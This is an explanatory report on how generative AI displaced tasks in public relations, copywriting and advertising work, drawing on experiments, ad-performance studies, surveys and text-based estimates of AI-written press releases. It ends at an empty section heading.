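# What early generative AI adoption in communications and marketing work reveals about task displacement

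## Communications and marketing work, and what it means for a task to be displaced

Communications and marketing work involves telling people about an organisation, a product or a cause, and finding out what they think of it. It includes public relations, corporate communications, copywriting and content writing, advertising, design for marketing, social media, market research and campaign management. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney, produce text, images, audio or video on request. Since 2022 they have been able to do a fair part of this work for very little money, so writers, marketers, press officers and advertising designers were among the first people whose paid tasks generative AI could take over.

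Taking over a task is different from taking a job. Task displacement means that a machine does work that people used to do for pay, whether or not anyone loses a job over it. Job loss means a fall in the number of people in employment. Suppose a hotel chain stops paying a freelancer for room descriptions because a marketing manager now generates them in ChatGPT. That is task displacement, and the chain employs exactly as many people as before. (The freelancer is worse off, and may not show up as a lost job in any statistic.)

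The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public during 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many studies of writing work use that date to separate "before" from "after". The date is a less exact dividing line for studies of designers, because image generators had already been available for months. From 2025 companies also sold agents, systems that carry out a string of steps on their own, such as researching a market, drafting emails and scheduling them.

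### Who does the work, and what they do

Official US statistics have no single category for communications and marketing work. Public relations specialists held about 314,500 US jobs in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Public Relations Specialists*. The bureau's *Market Research Analysts* counts market research analysts and marketing specialists together, at 941,700 jobs in 2024. Its *Advertising, Promotions, and Marketing Managers* lists 407,000 jobs for marketing managers and 27,000 for advertising and promotions managers. For visual work, *Economic State of Creative Professions*, a compilation by the design software company Adobe, lists 197,830 graphic designers and 25,610 film and video editors, many of whom never work on advertisements.

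These people also work for many kinds of employers. Only 12% of public relations specialists work for advertising and public relations agencies and related firms; schools and other educational services employ 14%, and government 11%. A study of agencies therefore misses most of the occupation. Writers are even harder to count. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*, many of them are self-employed, and a company's payroll does not include the freelancers it hires.

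Job titles vary a good deal, but the same eight tasks keep coming up in the duties that go with them.

| Task | What it involves | Who does much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting copy | Press releases, speeches, articles, product descriptions, social media posts | Copywriters, public relations specialists |
| Editing | Planning, reviewing and revising other people's text | Editors, senior writers |
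| Image and video production | Layouts, illustrations, advertisements, short films | Graphic designers, video editors |
| Research | Surveys, competitor studies, measuring whether a campaign worked | Market research analysts |
| Media relations | Answering reporters, arranging interviews, keeping up contacts | Public relations specialists |
| Campaign management | Budgets, buying advertising space, posting and updating content | Marketing specialists, advertising managers |
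| Strategy | Choosing the audience, the message and the price | Marketing managers, senior communications staff |
| Approval | Judging whether a piece is accurate, suitable and ready to publish | Managers, clients |

Writing is a smaller part of public relations work than outsiders might guess. O*NET's *Public Relations Specialists*, an entry in the US government's database of what each occupation involves, gives every task an importance score out of 100. Answering the media scores highest, at 89. Writing press releases and updating the website and social media accounts both score 85, while preparing or delivering speeches scores 59. By a rough count, five of the fifteen core tasks produce a piece of text. Most of the others consist of dealing with people, such as advising managers, coaching spokespeople and keeping up relations with community groups. In the same entry, 82% of the specialists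 who answered reported daily face-to-face discussions and 86% reported daily telephone use. A machine that drafted every press release would remove an important task but leave most of the job unchanged.

For a freelancer who writes only product descriptions, the task and the job are nearly the same thing.

### Why generative AI reached this work early

Communications and marketing work produces text and images, as did the first widely used generative AI systems. A company could try one on a blog post by typing a request and reading the result, without building hardware or connecting a database.

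Clients also buy a lot of this work by the piece. Some technical writers freelance for a fee per assignment, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes their assignments as short-term or recurring. Each article has its own brief, length and price, so a client can use AI for the next one without dismissing anyone or reorganising a department. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that freelance markets may show change quickly because a client can buy one component of a larger role. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Both companies have a commercial interest in the findings, but the reasoning holds up without their data.

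Mistakes in a draft usually do little harm, as long as somebody still has to approve it before it goes out. An editor can fix a clumsy paragraph in a newsletter in two minutes. Mistakes that get past approval can be much more serious, because a false statement sent to two hundred reporters during a product recall can't be called back. When O*NET asked public relations specialists how serious a mistake would be if it were not easy to correct, 24% answered "very serious" and another 29% "serious". One would therefore expect companies to hand over the drafting of routine copy early and the sign-off on sensitive statements late.

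### The task account of technological change

Research on AI and employment is now based mainly on analysing tasks. Older economic models treated technology as raising the productivity of labour in general, which makes it hard to explain why the same invention helps one worker and harms another. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes the task-based approach. To make anything, a firm needs a list of tasks done, and it assigns each one to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. The tasks cannot substitute for one another. For example, a campaign with excellent copy and no advertising space reaches nobody. When machines improve or get cheaper, some tasks move from people to machines, and the firm rearranges the rest around them.

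The best-known version of this account is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). When a machine takes over a task, demand for human work falls, which they call the displacement effect. But the task also costs less, so the firm can lower its prices and produce more, and it needs people for the tasks that the machine does not do. Technology also creates new tasks, which always raise the demand for labour. In communications and marketing work, these include checking AI drafts and building AI into a campaign process.

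The theory doesn't guarantee that the gains cover the losses. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their framework to industry data, they attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (above all in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. Economists call one particularly bad case "so-so automation". If a machine is only slightly cheaper than a copywriter, a firm may still use it, but the saving is too small to pay for much extra output, so the copywriter loses the work and there are few gains elsewhere to offset the loss.

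Economists call AI a substitute when it lowers demand for a kind of human work and a complement when it raises that demand. The same tool can be both in one office. A system that writes first drafts is a substitute for the junior writer, but it may be a complement to the editor, who has many more drafts to read.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this account. Its standard versions compare the economy before and after a change but skip the period in between, assuming that people who lose one kind of work move smoothly into another. In practice, people spend months unemployed or find that nobody wants their skills. Earlier studies also assumed that machines could do routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, but not non-routine ones. That division no longer holds, because generative AI learns implicit rules from examples and can do some non-routine thinking work.

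### An invented example

When work becomes cheaper, whether it takes up fewer hours in total depends heavily on how buyers respond to the lower price. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent.

An imaginary team produces 100 articles a month at 4 hours each, or 400 hours in all. AI then halves the hours per article, and the team halves its price. If the price elasticity of demand is constant at *e*, buyers now want 100 × 2^*e* articles a month, and each takes 2 hours.

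| Elasticity of demand | Articles a month | Hours of work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 283 | −29% |
| 1 | 200 | 400 | none |
| 1.5 | 283 | 566 | +41% |

The machine halves the human labour needed for each article in all three rows, but the team's total hours fall by more than a quarter in the top row and rise by two-fifths in the bottom row. In the middle row, the team still works 400 hours, so employment figures based on headcount would show no change even though each article takes half as much human labour as before.

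The example also assumes that buyers get the whole saving. The share they get affects total hours nearly as much as how strongly they respond to price. If the team halves its hours per article but cuts its price by only a quarter, then with an elasticity of 1, buyers take 133 articles and total hours fall by a third. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 for total hours to stay the same.

The price elasticity of demand surely differs within the field, so an average for "marketing content" would hide the differences. A shop with 5,000 products needs 5,000 product descriptions, and a lower price will not lead it to order 10,000. But a lower price might increase demand for advertisements, because a company can use extra versions for different audiences and test them against each other.

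Official forecasters expect slow growth for some of these occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 2% more jobs for public relations specialists between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5% for the whole economy, and says the growing use of AI in social media may soften demand. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) adds that generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in a broad group that includes design and media. The bureau adjusts for new technology conservatively, generally when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change, so its mild forecasts partly reflect a cautious method and deserve less weight than their precision suggests.

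### Where displacement can show

A company can change how its staff do a task, what it buys from outsiders, whom it hires, and how many people it keeps and what it pays them. It can make any one of these changes without the others, and each appears in different records.

An employee who used to write the newsletter from scratch may now correct an AI draft instead. This change doesn't appear in invoices or payroll records, and researchers could detect it only through an experiment, a survey or a log of AI use. The employee may spend the hours saved on other tasks.

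Outside spending is easier to cut than staff. When a company no longer needs a monthly batch of articles, it stops ordering them, and a freelancer or an agency loses the work. Chin and colleagues observe that technology can change tasks well before occupations disappear or new jobs enter official statistics. Freelance orders are one place such a change could appear first.

Hiring is the next most difficult case, because a company can shrink a team without dismissing anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 23,000 openings a year for public relations specialists, roughly 7% of the occupation, mostly to replace people who move to another occupation or stop working. If employers left a large share of those posts empty, the occupation would shrink within a few years with almost no layoffs, and the people who lost out would be those looking for a first job.

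Pay can rise or fall even when employment stays the same. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain why, drawing on work by Autor and Thompson. If AI lets people with less training do a job competently, more of them can apply for it, and the wage premium for expertise shrinks. If AI removes the simple parts of a job and leaves the difficult ones, fewer people qualify, and the premium grows. The first case applies to a copywriter whose value lay in writing clean prose quickly, and the second may apply to one who knows pharmaceutical advertising law.

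### Separating AI from everything else

Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks that make up an occupation. Researchers score it by rating tasks or abilities, or by matching them to records of AI use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that exposure does not imply job loss, higher productivity or a change in wages.

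Advertising budgets also rise and fall with interest rates and the general state of business, so a drop in writing work after November 2022 proves little by itself. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a comparison group. In an invented example, if advertisements for freelance writers fall by 30% while those for work that AI can barely do fall by 10%, the method attributes the 20-point gap to AI, assuming that both would have changed by the same percentage without it. That assumption is more believable if the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. The main weakness is that AI may have affected the comparison group too. If AI caused 5 points of that group's fall, its real effect on writers was 25 points. If AI instead created work in the comparison group and made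 its fall 5 points smaller, the real effect was 15 points. Checking earlier years can't rule out either possibility, because both arise only after the tools appear.

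## Experiments on writing and advertising tasks

A randomised experiment avoids the need to find a comparison group unaffected by AI. Researchers choose at random who may use the tool, so people with and without it should otherwise differ only by chance. But the evidence is narrow, because the main experiments on communications and marketing work lasted from under an hour to a few hours, and no employer in them hired or dismissed anybody.

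### Press releases and short reports, early 2023

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online two months after ChatGPT's release and paid each to do two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks. The tasks included press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails. Only about one in ten participants was a marketer, and managers were the largest group.

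Everyone did the first task unaided. Half then signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated program, so that both groups had to open an account. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. Participants with better grades received bigger bonuses.

The group not offered ChatGPT spent an average of 27 minutes on the second task. The group offered ChatGPT spent 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and received grades that were 18% higher. The effect on people who used the tool was probably larger, because a fifth of those offered ChatGPT didn't use it and between 10% and 20% of the other group did.

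A third of the group with access to ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unchanged. Another 53% reported editing it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and longer editing didn't bring better grades. When Noy and Zhang gave graders raw ChatGPT output, it scored as well as the texts people had submitted with its help. So beyond the request, people contributed little that a grader could detect. ChatGPT almost entirely displaced the task of writing, even though every participant still got paid. The tasks favored this result because they didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, where an editor would have had to fix the output.

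### Consultants with a shoe to launch and a brand to choose

Later in 2023, a larger team ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. The final version of the paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal *Organization Science*. After completing a first task unaided, the consultants worked either with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts.

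About half of the participants, 385 people, had to plan the launch of a new shoe. Their 18 tasks included listing ideas, dividing customers into segments, drafting the marketing copy for a press release and writing a memo to inspire employees. The other 373 analysed a company's brands and told its chief executive which one had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet they used seemed complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. The designers built this case so that GPT-4, given the instructions and the files, would get it wrong.

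| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe launch** | | | |
| Quality, graded 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand analysis** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence, graded 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe launch, AI raised grades for writing and persuasion as well as for ideas and analysis. Design students with footwear experience regraded all 18 tasks and found slightly larger gains. But when design students scored only the creativity of single shoe ideas, the advantage shrank to between 12% and 14%, compared with 30% or more on the main measure. Much of AI's benefit seems to have come from how the ideas were developed and presented.

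In the brand analysis, consultants with AI finished sooner and wrote more convincing recommendations, but they were wrong more often. The graders who judged coherence didn't know the right answer, and they preferred the AI-assisted texts even among the wrong recommendations. A marketing director who has to approve such a recommendation is in roughly the same position. Good prose used to be weak evidence that somebody had thought carefully, but it wasn't in this experiment. Some of the time saved on the draft would therefore have to go into checking it, and the experiment didn't count that time.

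The researchers tested only one case and chose it because GPT-4 was weak at it, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often AI misleads marketers. They note that a new model can do tasks that earlier models couldn't. The version they used dates from April 2023, and a current model would probably find the clue in the interviews.

### Making advertisements with a human or an AI partner

Both experiments measured quality by graders' opinions, and neither involved images. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had people make complete advertisements and then paid to run them. The figures that follow come from their October 2026 revision. In October 2024, they put 2,234 members of the US public into a shared online workspace for 40 minutes to make display advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned each participant a partner, either another person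 or an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent could send messages, rewrite copy, pick images and order new ones from the image generator DALL-E 3. Human partners could do all of this too, so the human pairs also had access to an AI image generator.

Participants weren't told in advance whether their partner was a human or an AI, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner worked it out. People paired with an AI sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs and made 73% fewer direct edits to the copy. More of their messages were about content and planning, and fewer were friendly chat. Their effort shifted from writing the advertisement themselves to telling the AI what to write.

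People working with an AI agent also submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people in human pairs, so each advertisement took a third less human time. Part of that increase may come from not having a colleague to consult. Both partners in a human pair had to confirm each submission, a delay that someone working alone would also have avoided, and Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone for comparison. They conclude that the agent was a partial substitute for a second person, and the design can't support a much stronger claim. Two people together still produced more advertisements than one person with an agent.

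A separate panel of 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Working with AI raised the rating for text by 0.32 points and lowered the rating for images by 0.14. The raters were about equally likely to say they would click on advertisements made with and without AI. The AI teams' copy was also more similar in wording, which could matter to a brand trying to stand out but can't be seen in the ratings of individual advertisements.

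Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in January and February 2025, where the ads received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. They found no overall difference in the share of viewers who clicked, the cost of a click or the time people spent reading the report afterwards. A rough calculation from their standard error rules out a difference in click rates of much more than 6% in either direction.

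Ju and Aral argue that there was a small gain in clicks despite the null result. Advertisements with better-rated text got about 3.5% more clicks for each point on the scale, so the better text from AI teams should have raised clicks by around 1%. This argument is weaker than the main result because the experiment randomly assigned partners, not text quality, and well-written advertisements may differ from poor ones in other ways. If the argument is right, a gain of a third of a point in ratings, a clear improvement by the standards of these experiments, raised clicks by only about 1%. Gains in rated quality elsewhere may be worth similarly little to a client.

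### AI-made advertisements against human ones

A much larger comparison also found little difference. Researchers from Columbia, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and the Technical University of Munich studied ads on Taboola, an advertising platform whose customers can generate ads with its GenAI Ad Maker tool. The Technical University of Munich says the data covered more than 16 billion impressions and 7,000 advertisers. Taboola commissioned the work, according to AdNews' *Study* (2026), and has an obvious interest in the result.

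The AI tool was not assigned at random, so the researchers looked for "sibling ads", pairs from the same advertiser, campaign and day, with one ad made by AI and the other by people. The trade publication MediaPost reports that in the raw data viewers clicked on 0.76% of the AI ads and 0.65% of the human ones. This 17% lead disappeared under the tightest statistical controls, presumably because the tool had been more popular in campaigns that would have done well anyway. Conversions, the purchases or sign-ups that follow a click, did not suffer, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*.

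In the Taboola comparison, the AI advertisements that did best were those that viewers took for human work. This may be because people dislike AI, or because images with odd hands or a plastic sheen are bad images. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Other research points to a penalty for disclosure. *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* (2025), a news summary of work at New York University and Emory University, reports that ads made entirely by AI drew 19% more clicks than human-made ones, while ads that AI had only modified did no better or did worse. It also reports that a label disclosing AI cut clicks by 31.5%. The account is second-hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If the result for AI-modified ads holds up, it conflicts with the common advice to let people create and AI polish.

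AI advertisements tend to do better in preference tests than in clicks. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 400 people compared advertisements tailored to personality traits and split almost evenly, with 51.1% for the AI versions and 48.9% for those by human experts. In a second test, which used advertisements based on general principles of persuasion, 59.1% preferred the AI versions. Given the results on X, a survey lead of that size is a poor guide to sales.

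*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised tests of how seven AI applications affected sales at an online retailer. In one test, about 4.8 million consumers saw either product descriptions written by people or the same descriptions with AI text added. This test can show whether the added text increased sales, but not whether the human descriptions were still necessary, because both groups saw them.

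AI can displace copywriters and designers without producing better ads than they do. If both versions get the same clicks, a cost-conscious advertiser would choose the cheaper one, and *LLM-Generated Ads* describes the marginal cost of the AI versions as close to zero. A large labelling penalty would change that calculation, at least where the law or the platform requires labels.

### Weaker and stronger writers

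Noy and Zhang have the clearest evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger writers. Participants' grades on the first and second tasks were less closely correlated among those with access to ChatGPT (0.14) than among those without it (0.41). With ChatGPT, participants with low first grades gained one to two points, while those with high first grades maintained their grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

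The consultants showed a similar pattern on the shoe launch. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that those in the lower half on the first task improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. This comparison includes only people who had AI and measures their change from one task to the next. Some of the lower half had done unusually badly on the first task and would have improved without help, so the true difference is probably smaller. Noy and Zhang's study had a comparison group, which protects its result against this problem.

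If a third of a group submits ChatGPT's text unchanged and most of the rest barely edit it, their grades converge because ChatGPT wrote most of the text, not because the weak writers became good ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this copying "passive pasting" and regard it as a sign of automation rather than learning. They also find that convergence is much less regular on complex tasks, where weaker workers gain more in some cases and stronger workers in others.

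The distinction hardly matters to an employer who just needs a press release, since the release is fine either way, but it does affect pay. As described earlier, the premium for clean prose shrinks, while a writer who would have noticed the interview notes in the brand case is worth as much as before.

### From minutes saved to people employed

A 40% time saving on press releases saves less than 40% of a press officer's time, because drafting is only part of the job. In a hypothetical ten-person office that spends a third of its hours drafting, it would free about 13% of the office's time, or the work of 1.3 people. The manager could reduce employment by leaving the next vacancy open, or could keep the same number of staff and have them send out more releases or spend longer on the phone with reporters.

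The experiments cannot show which choice managers make, because Noy and Zhang fixed the number of pieces and measured the time, while Ju and Aral fixed the time and counted the pieces. In a real office both can change, so the total hours depend on demand, as in the earlier example of the 100 articles. Noy and Zhang suggested, offered only as a guess, that demand for advertising and communication might not grow as much as demand for programming, in which case employment would fall.

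The saving is also likely to be smaller at work than in an experiment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the productivity gains at 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments, and they classify more than 70% of the experimental studies as tests of simple, well-defined tasks. Real briefs are often neither simple nor well defined. When Noy and Zhang contacted their participants again after two weeks, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT in their jobs said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers or products. The shoe launch exercise lacked this kind of context too. A footwear executive who checked it said the only missing step was how the new shoe would fit the company's existing range, but the company was fictional and had no range. The exercise also had no client to reject the second draft and no record of what the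 brand had promised the year before.

However, GPT-3.5, the GPT-4 of spring 2023 and GPT-4o are all long out of date. Better models would presumably save more time on the same short tasks, and they may no longer have the weakness with images that Ju and Aral found. It is much harder to guess from these results how much more time they would save on a campaign with a difficult client and ten years of history.

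Even a reliable estimate of hours saved would not show which workers' hours were saved. Noy and Zhang asked whether the best way to produce advertising with ChatGPT would be for one senior manager to give it general direction or for ten junior staff to write prompts and edit the output. These arrangements imply very different numbers of entry-level jobs, but the experiment did not test them because all the participants worked alone.

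## Surveys and usage records of who adopted the tools and for what

The participants in those experiments used AI because a researcher gave it to them, whereas people at work have to find it useful enough to keep using it. Surveys, published text and chat records give some idea of how many people in communications and marketing kept using it, and whether they were ahead of people in other occupations.

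### Public relations specialists and marketers compared with other workers

The best source is the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Its designers copied many questions word for word from the government's employment survey, so they can check part of the results against official figures. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) pooled four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, with 13,920 employed respondents. They defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

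Of the public relations specialists, 80.4% said yes, as did 78.7% of market research analysts and marketing specialists. Both groups were among the ten occupations with the highest rates, which were similar to the rate for software developers (78.8%). The rate across all workers was 45% in May 2026.

The exact ranking means little because the samples are probably small. Roughly one US worker in 500 is a public relations specialist, so a sample that mirrored the workforce would include about 30 of them, with a margin of error of around 14 percentage points. The marketing figure would come from about 80 people. But even the bottom of those ranges is far above 45%, so the survey still supports the claim that this work adopted AI heavily. It is weaker evidence of early adoption, because these waves began almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Other office workers are also catching up. In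 FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), a data series from the same survey, use in management occupations rose from 49.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 71.9% a year later.

Bick and colleagues also showed respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, then which of those they regularly used AI for. Among people who develop marketing plans or strategies, 55% used it for that task. No task in the economy passed 70%. Adoption in an occupation can still reach 80% because workers use AI for different tasks, and anyone who uses it for at least one is counted.

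People who do the same task also differ a lot in how they use AI. Differences between tasks explain about 11% of the variation in who uses AI for what, and tasks and individual differences together explain 44%. One copywriter may use AI for nearly everything while another with identical duties doesn't use it at all, so an average for copywriting would not describe either one.

Frequent use was also much rarer than any use, at least at first. In an earlier paper on the same survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that in late 2024, 23% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 9% had used it every workday. They estimated that AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all work hours. More people have started using it since then, but the average number of hours each user spends with it at work per week has stayed flat.

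Estimates of AI adoption vary widely, largely because surveys count different things. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, a Federal Reserve staff note compared three measures from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI in the Census Bureau's survey, about 41% of workers used generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, and an Atlanta Fed survey implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. If one marketing assistant in a company of 20,000 people uses ChatGPT, that could count as one firm, one worker or 20,000 members of the labour force. The consultancy McKinsey's widely quoted figure uses the broadest kind of measure, in which an organisation can count as using AI even if most of its employees never do. Daftari (2026) reports in *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing* that nearly nine in ten McKinsey respondents said their organisations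 used AI in at least one business function in 2025.

### The profession's own surveys

Trade surveys include more specific questions about communications and marketing, but their respondents are usually self-selected. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases for a fee, surveyed nearly 1,000 communications professionals in North America, Europe, the Middle East, India, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and announced the result as *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025). The finding as HispanicAd reprinted it is milder, with more than half of *companies* using generative AI for "some press release components". That would include a company whose press officer asks ChatGPT for a headline and writes the rest by hand.

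Other surveys asked managers how they expected their teams to change. In The Conference Board's March 2026 brief *How AI May Change Marketing and Communications Teams*, more than a third of marketers and communicators expected their teams to have more technical or data-literate people and more AI-focused roles within two years. Only 15% of communicators and 10% of marketers expected no significant change in structure. According to Marketing Dive, the survey reached 67 chief marketing officers and 100 communications chiefs, so those percentages represent about 15 communicators and 7 marketers. The Conference Board concludes that marketers are further along than communicators, which may be right, but the gap between 15% and 10% is too small to support that conclusion.

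The same survey found no sign that AI had eased these executives' workloads. destinationCRM's *CMOs and CCOs Seeing Improved Budgets and Tougher Workloads* reports that communications chiefs' satisfaction with their workload fell by 20 points between June 2025 and early 2026, to 34%. The Conference Board's head of marketing research named AI as one cause, along with expectations and market conditions.

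Forrester's *AI Is Reshaping B2B Brand And Communications Investments* covers a 2026 survey of brand and communications leaders at companies that sell to other businesses. Most planned no significant change in headcount. More leaders than in earlier years expected to cut creative services and content production, while leaders planned to hire for websites, social media and "content functions". Content may appear on both lists because departments want fewer people producing pieces and more people deciding what to publish. Forrester, a research firm, sells the full results to clients. Its public summary gives the direction of these changes but no percentages, so it can't support an estimate of how many jobs are at stake.

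The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body for online advertising, found that 37% of US advertising professionals had concerns about AI displacing jobs, according to EMARKETER's *From entry-level to the C-suite, AI is shaking up marketing jobs*. An EMARKETER analyst says content generation remains the most common use of AI among marketers, but neither this nor the survey result shows that anyone has lost work.

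### Why trade surveys tend to run high

Most people who receive a trade questionnaire never answer it. The CMO Survey, which has regularly surveyed US marketing leaders since 2008, reports its response rate more openly than most. Its *Marketing Contracts Under Economic Pressure Despite Growing Value and AI Gains* (2026) reports 308 replies from 2,111 people in January 2026, a response rate of 14.6%. Of those who replied, 97% were vice-presidents or above.

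A low response rate biases a survey's estimate of AI adoption only if users and non-users reply at different rates. Suppose half of all marketing departments use AI, and 20% of the users but only 10% of the non-users answer a questionnaire. The overall response rate is then 15%, about the same as The CMO Survey's, and two-thirds of the respondents are users. The estimated adoption rate would be 67% instead of 50%, even if every respondent answered truthfully.

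Surveys can also overstate adoption when senior respondents answer for a whole company, because one pilot project is enough for a "yes". Asking whether someone has *ever* used a tool has a similar effect, because it counts a single try in 2023 the same as daily use. Some sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Writer, an AI software company, found that 49% of executives said employees were left to figure out AI tools on their own. That may well be true, but it also suits a company that sells businesses a more organised way to use them.

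Surveys can also understate AI use. EMARKETER's analysts describe "shadow use" by employees who fear that colleagues will think them lazy or replaceable, and who may deny using AI when asked. Bick and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound because people may not realise that a writing suggestion inside ordinary software comes from generative AI.

### Estimating AI use from the text itself

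Researchers can also estimate AI use from published text, without relying on self-reports. Detectors often misjudge single documents, but researchers can still estimate roughly how much of a large body of text came from AI. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method to analyze peer reviews of scientific papers, and they later applied it to press releases.

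Researchers first collect texts of the relevant kind from before ChatGPT, which people must have written. They build a second collection by giving a language model the same instructions that human authors get. They then record what share of the sentences in each collection contain each word. The original study used only adjectives, which gave the steadiest results. The use of some adjectives changed sharply after ChatGPT's release. For example, reviewers for one AI conference became about 35 times as likely to use "meticulous" in a sentence.

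To illustrate the method with a single word, suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences, and 3% of the sentences in this month's press releases. A mixture of 80% human and 20% AI text would produce that 3% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%), so the estimated AI share of the press releases is 20%.

The real calculation combines many words. For each sentence *x*, the researchers work out *P*(*x*), the probability of its pattern of words if a person wrote it, and *Q*(*x*), the probability if AI did. They get each one by multiplying the chances that every word on the list is present or absent, as if the words occurred independently. They then look for the AI share α that makes the whole collection most likely, which means maximising

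log-likelihood(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)]

over all the sentences. A sentence with typical AI wording pulls α up, and one with typical human wording pulls it down. The method never has to decide who wrote any particular sentence.

To check the press release version of the method, the researchers mixed known human and AI text, with the AI share ranging from 0% to 25%, and compared the estimates with the true proportions. The error stayed below 3.3 percentage points. All the human text in this test dated from before ChatGPT, so the test cannot show how accurate the method is for newer models or for AI text that people have edited to remove typical words such as "pivotal".

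### Rapid growth in 2023, then a plateau

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, applied the method to 537,413 corporate press releases and several other kinds of text. Before ChatGPT's release, the estimates for press releases were around 2% to 3%, which were false positives. The estimates began to rise a few months after the release.

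| Text | Estimated AI share in 2023 | Estimated AI share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September) |
| Press releases on PR Newswire | 16.4% (December) | 16.5% (September) |
| United Nations press releases | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter) |
| Consumer complaints about financial companies | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August) |
| Job advertisements from small organisations | about 5–10% (October) | no data |

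The estimates are shares of sentences, so the 24% in the top row could mean that AI wrote a quarter of the releases outright or half the text in half of them. News coverage reported it as AI writing nearly a quarter of corporate press releases. Newswire also had the fewest releases of any platform after ChatGPT's launch, too few for the more detailed checks that Liang and colleagues ran on the others. The 16.5% for PR Newswire is a safer figure for corporate public relations.

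The share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed is also much lower than the 57% in PR Newswire's own survey, which counts companies that use AI for any component. Both figures could be correct, since they measure different things and the survey came a year later. The share of sentences is closer to what matters for task displacement.

People complaining about their banks used AI for about as much of their text as companies on PR Newswire did, which suggests that press officers were not unusually early adopters. In job advertisements, younger firms used AI much more than older ones. In the small-organisation sample, the share of text written with AI reached 14.1% for firms founded after 2015, compared with 4.0% for those founded before 1980. Across all LinkedIn advertisements, where large employers dominate, the share was 3% to 4%.

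Communications and marketing look further along in adopting AI than financial analysis does. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search of 32,516 analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024 that found AI text in only 105, about 0.3%. The search used a detector with a strict threshold for single documents, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The stakes of a document seem to affect AI use within companies too. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes recent informal work that extended text measurement to executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls, and found little sign of AI in the formal filings that US companies make to the securities regulator.

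Liang and colleagues offer two explanations for the plateau. Everyone willing to use AI for this may have started by late 2023, or AI text may have become harder to recognise as models and users improved. Their method misses heavily edited text, so they suggest treating the estimates as a lower bound. If newer models use fewer of the telltale words, the estimate could stay flat while actual use grew.

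### Growth on the web since 2024

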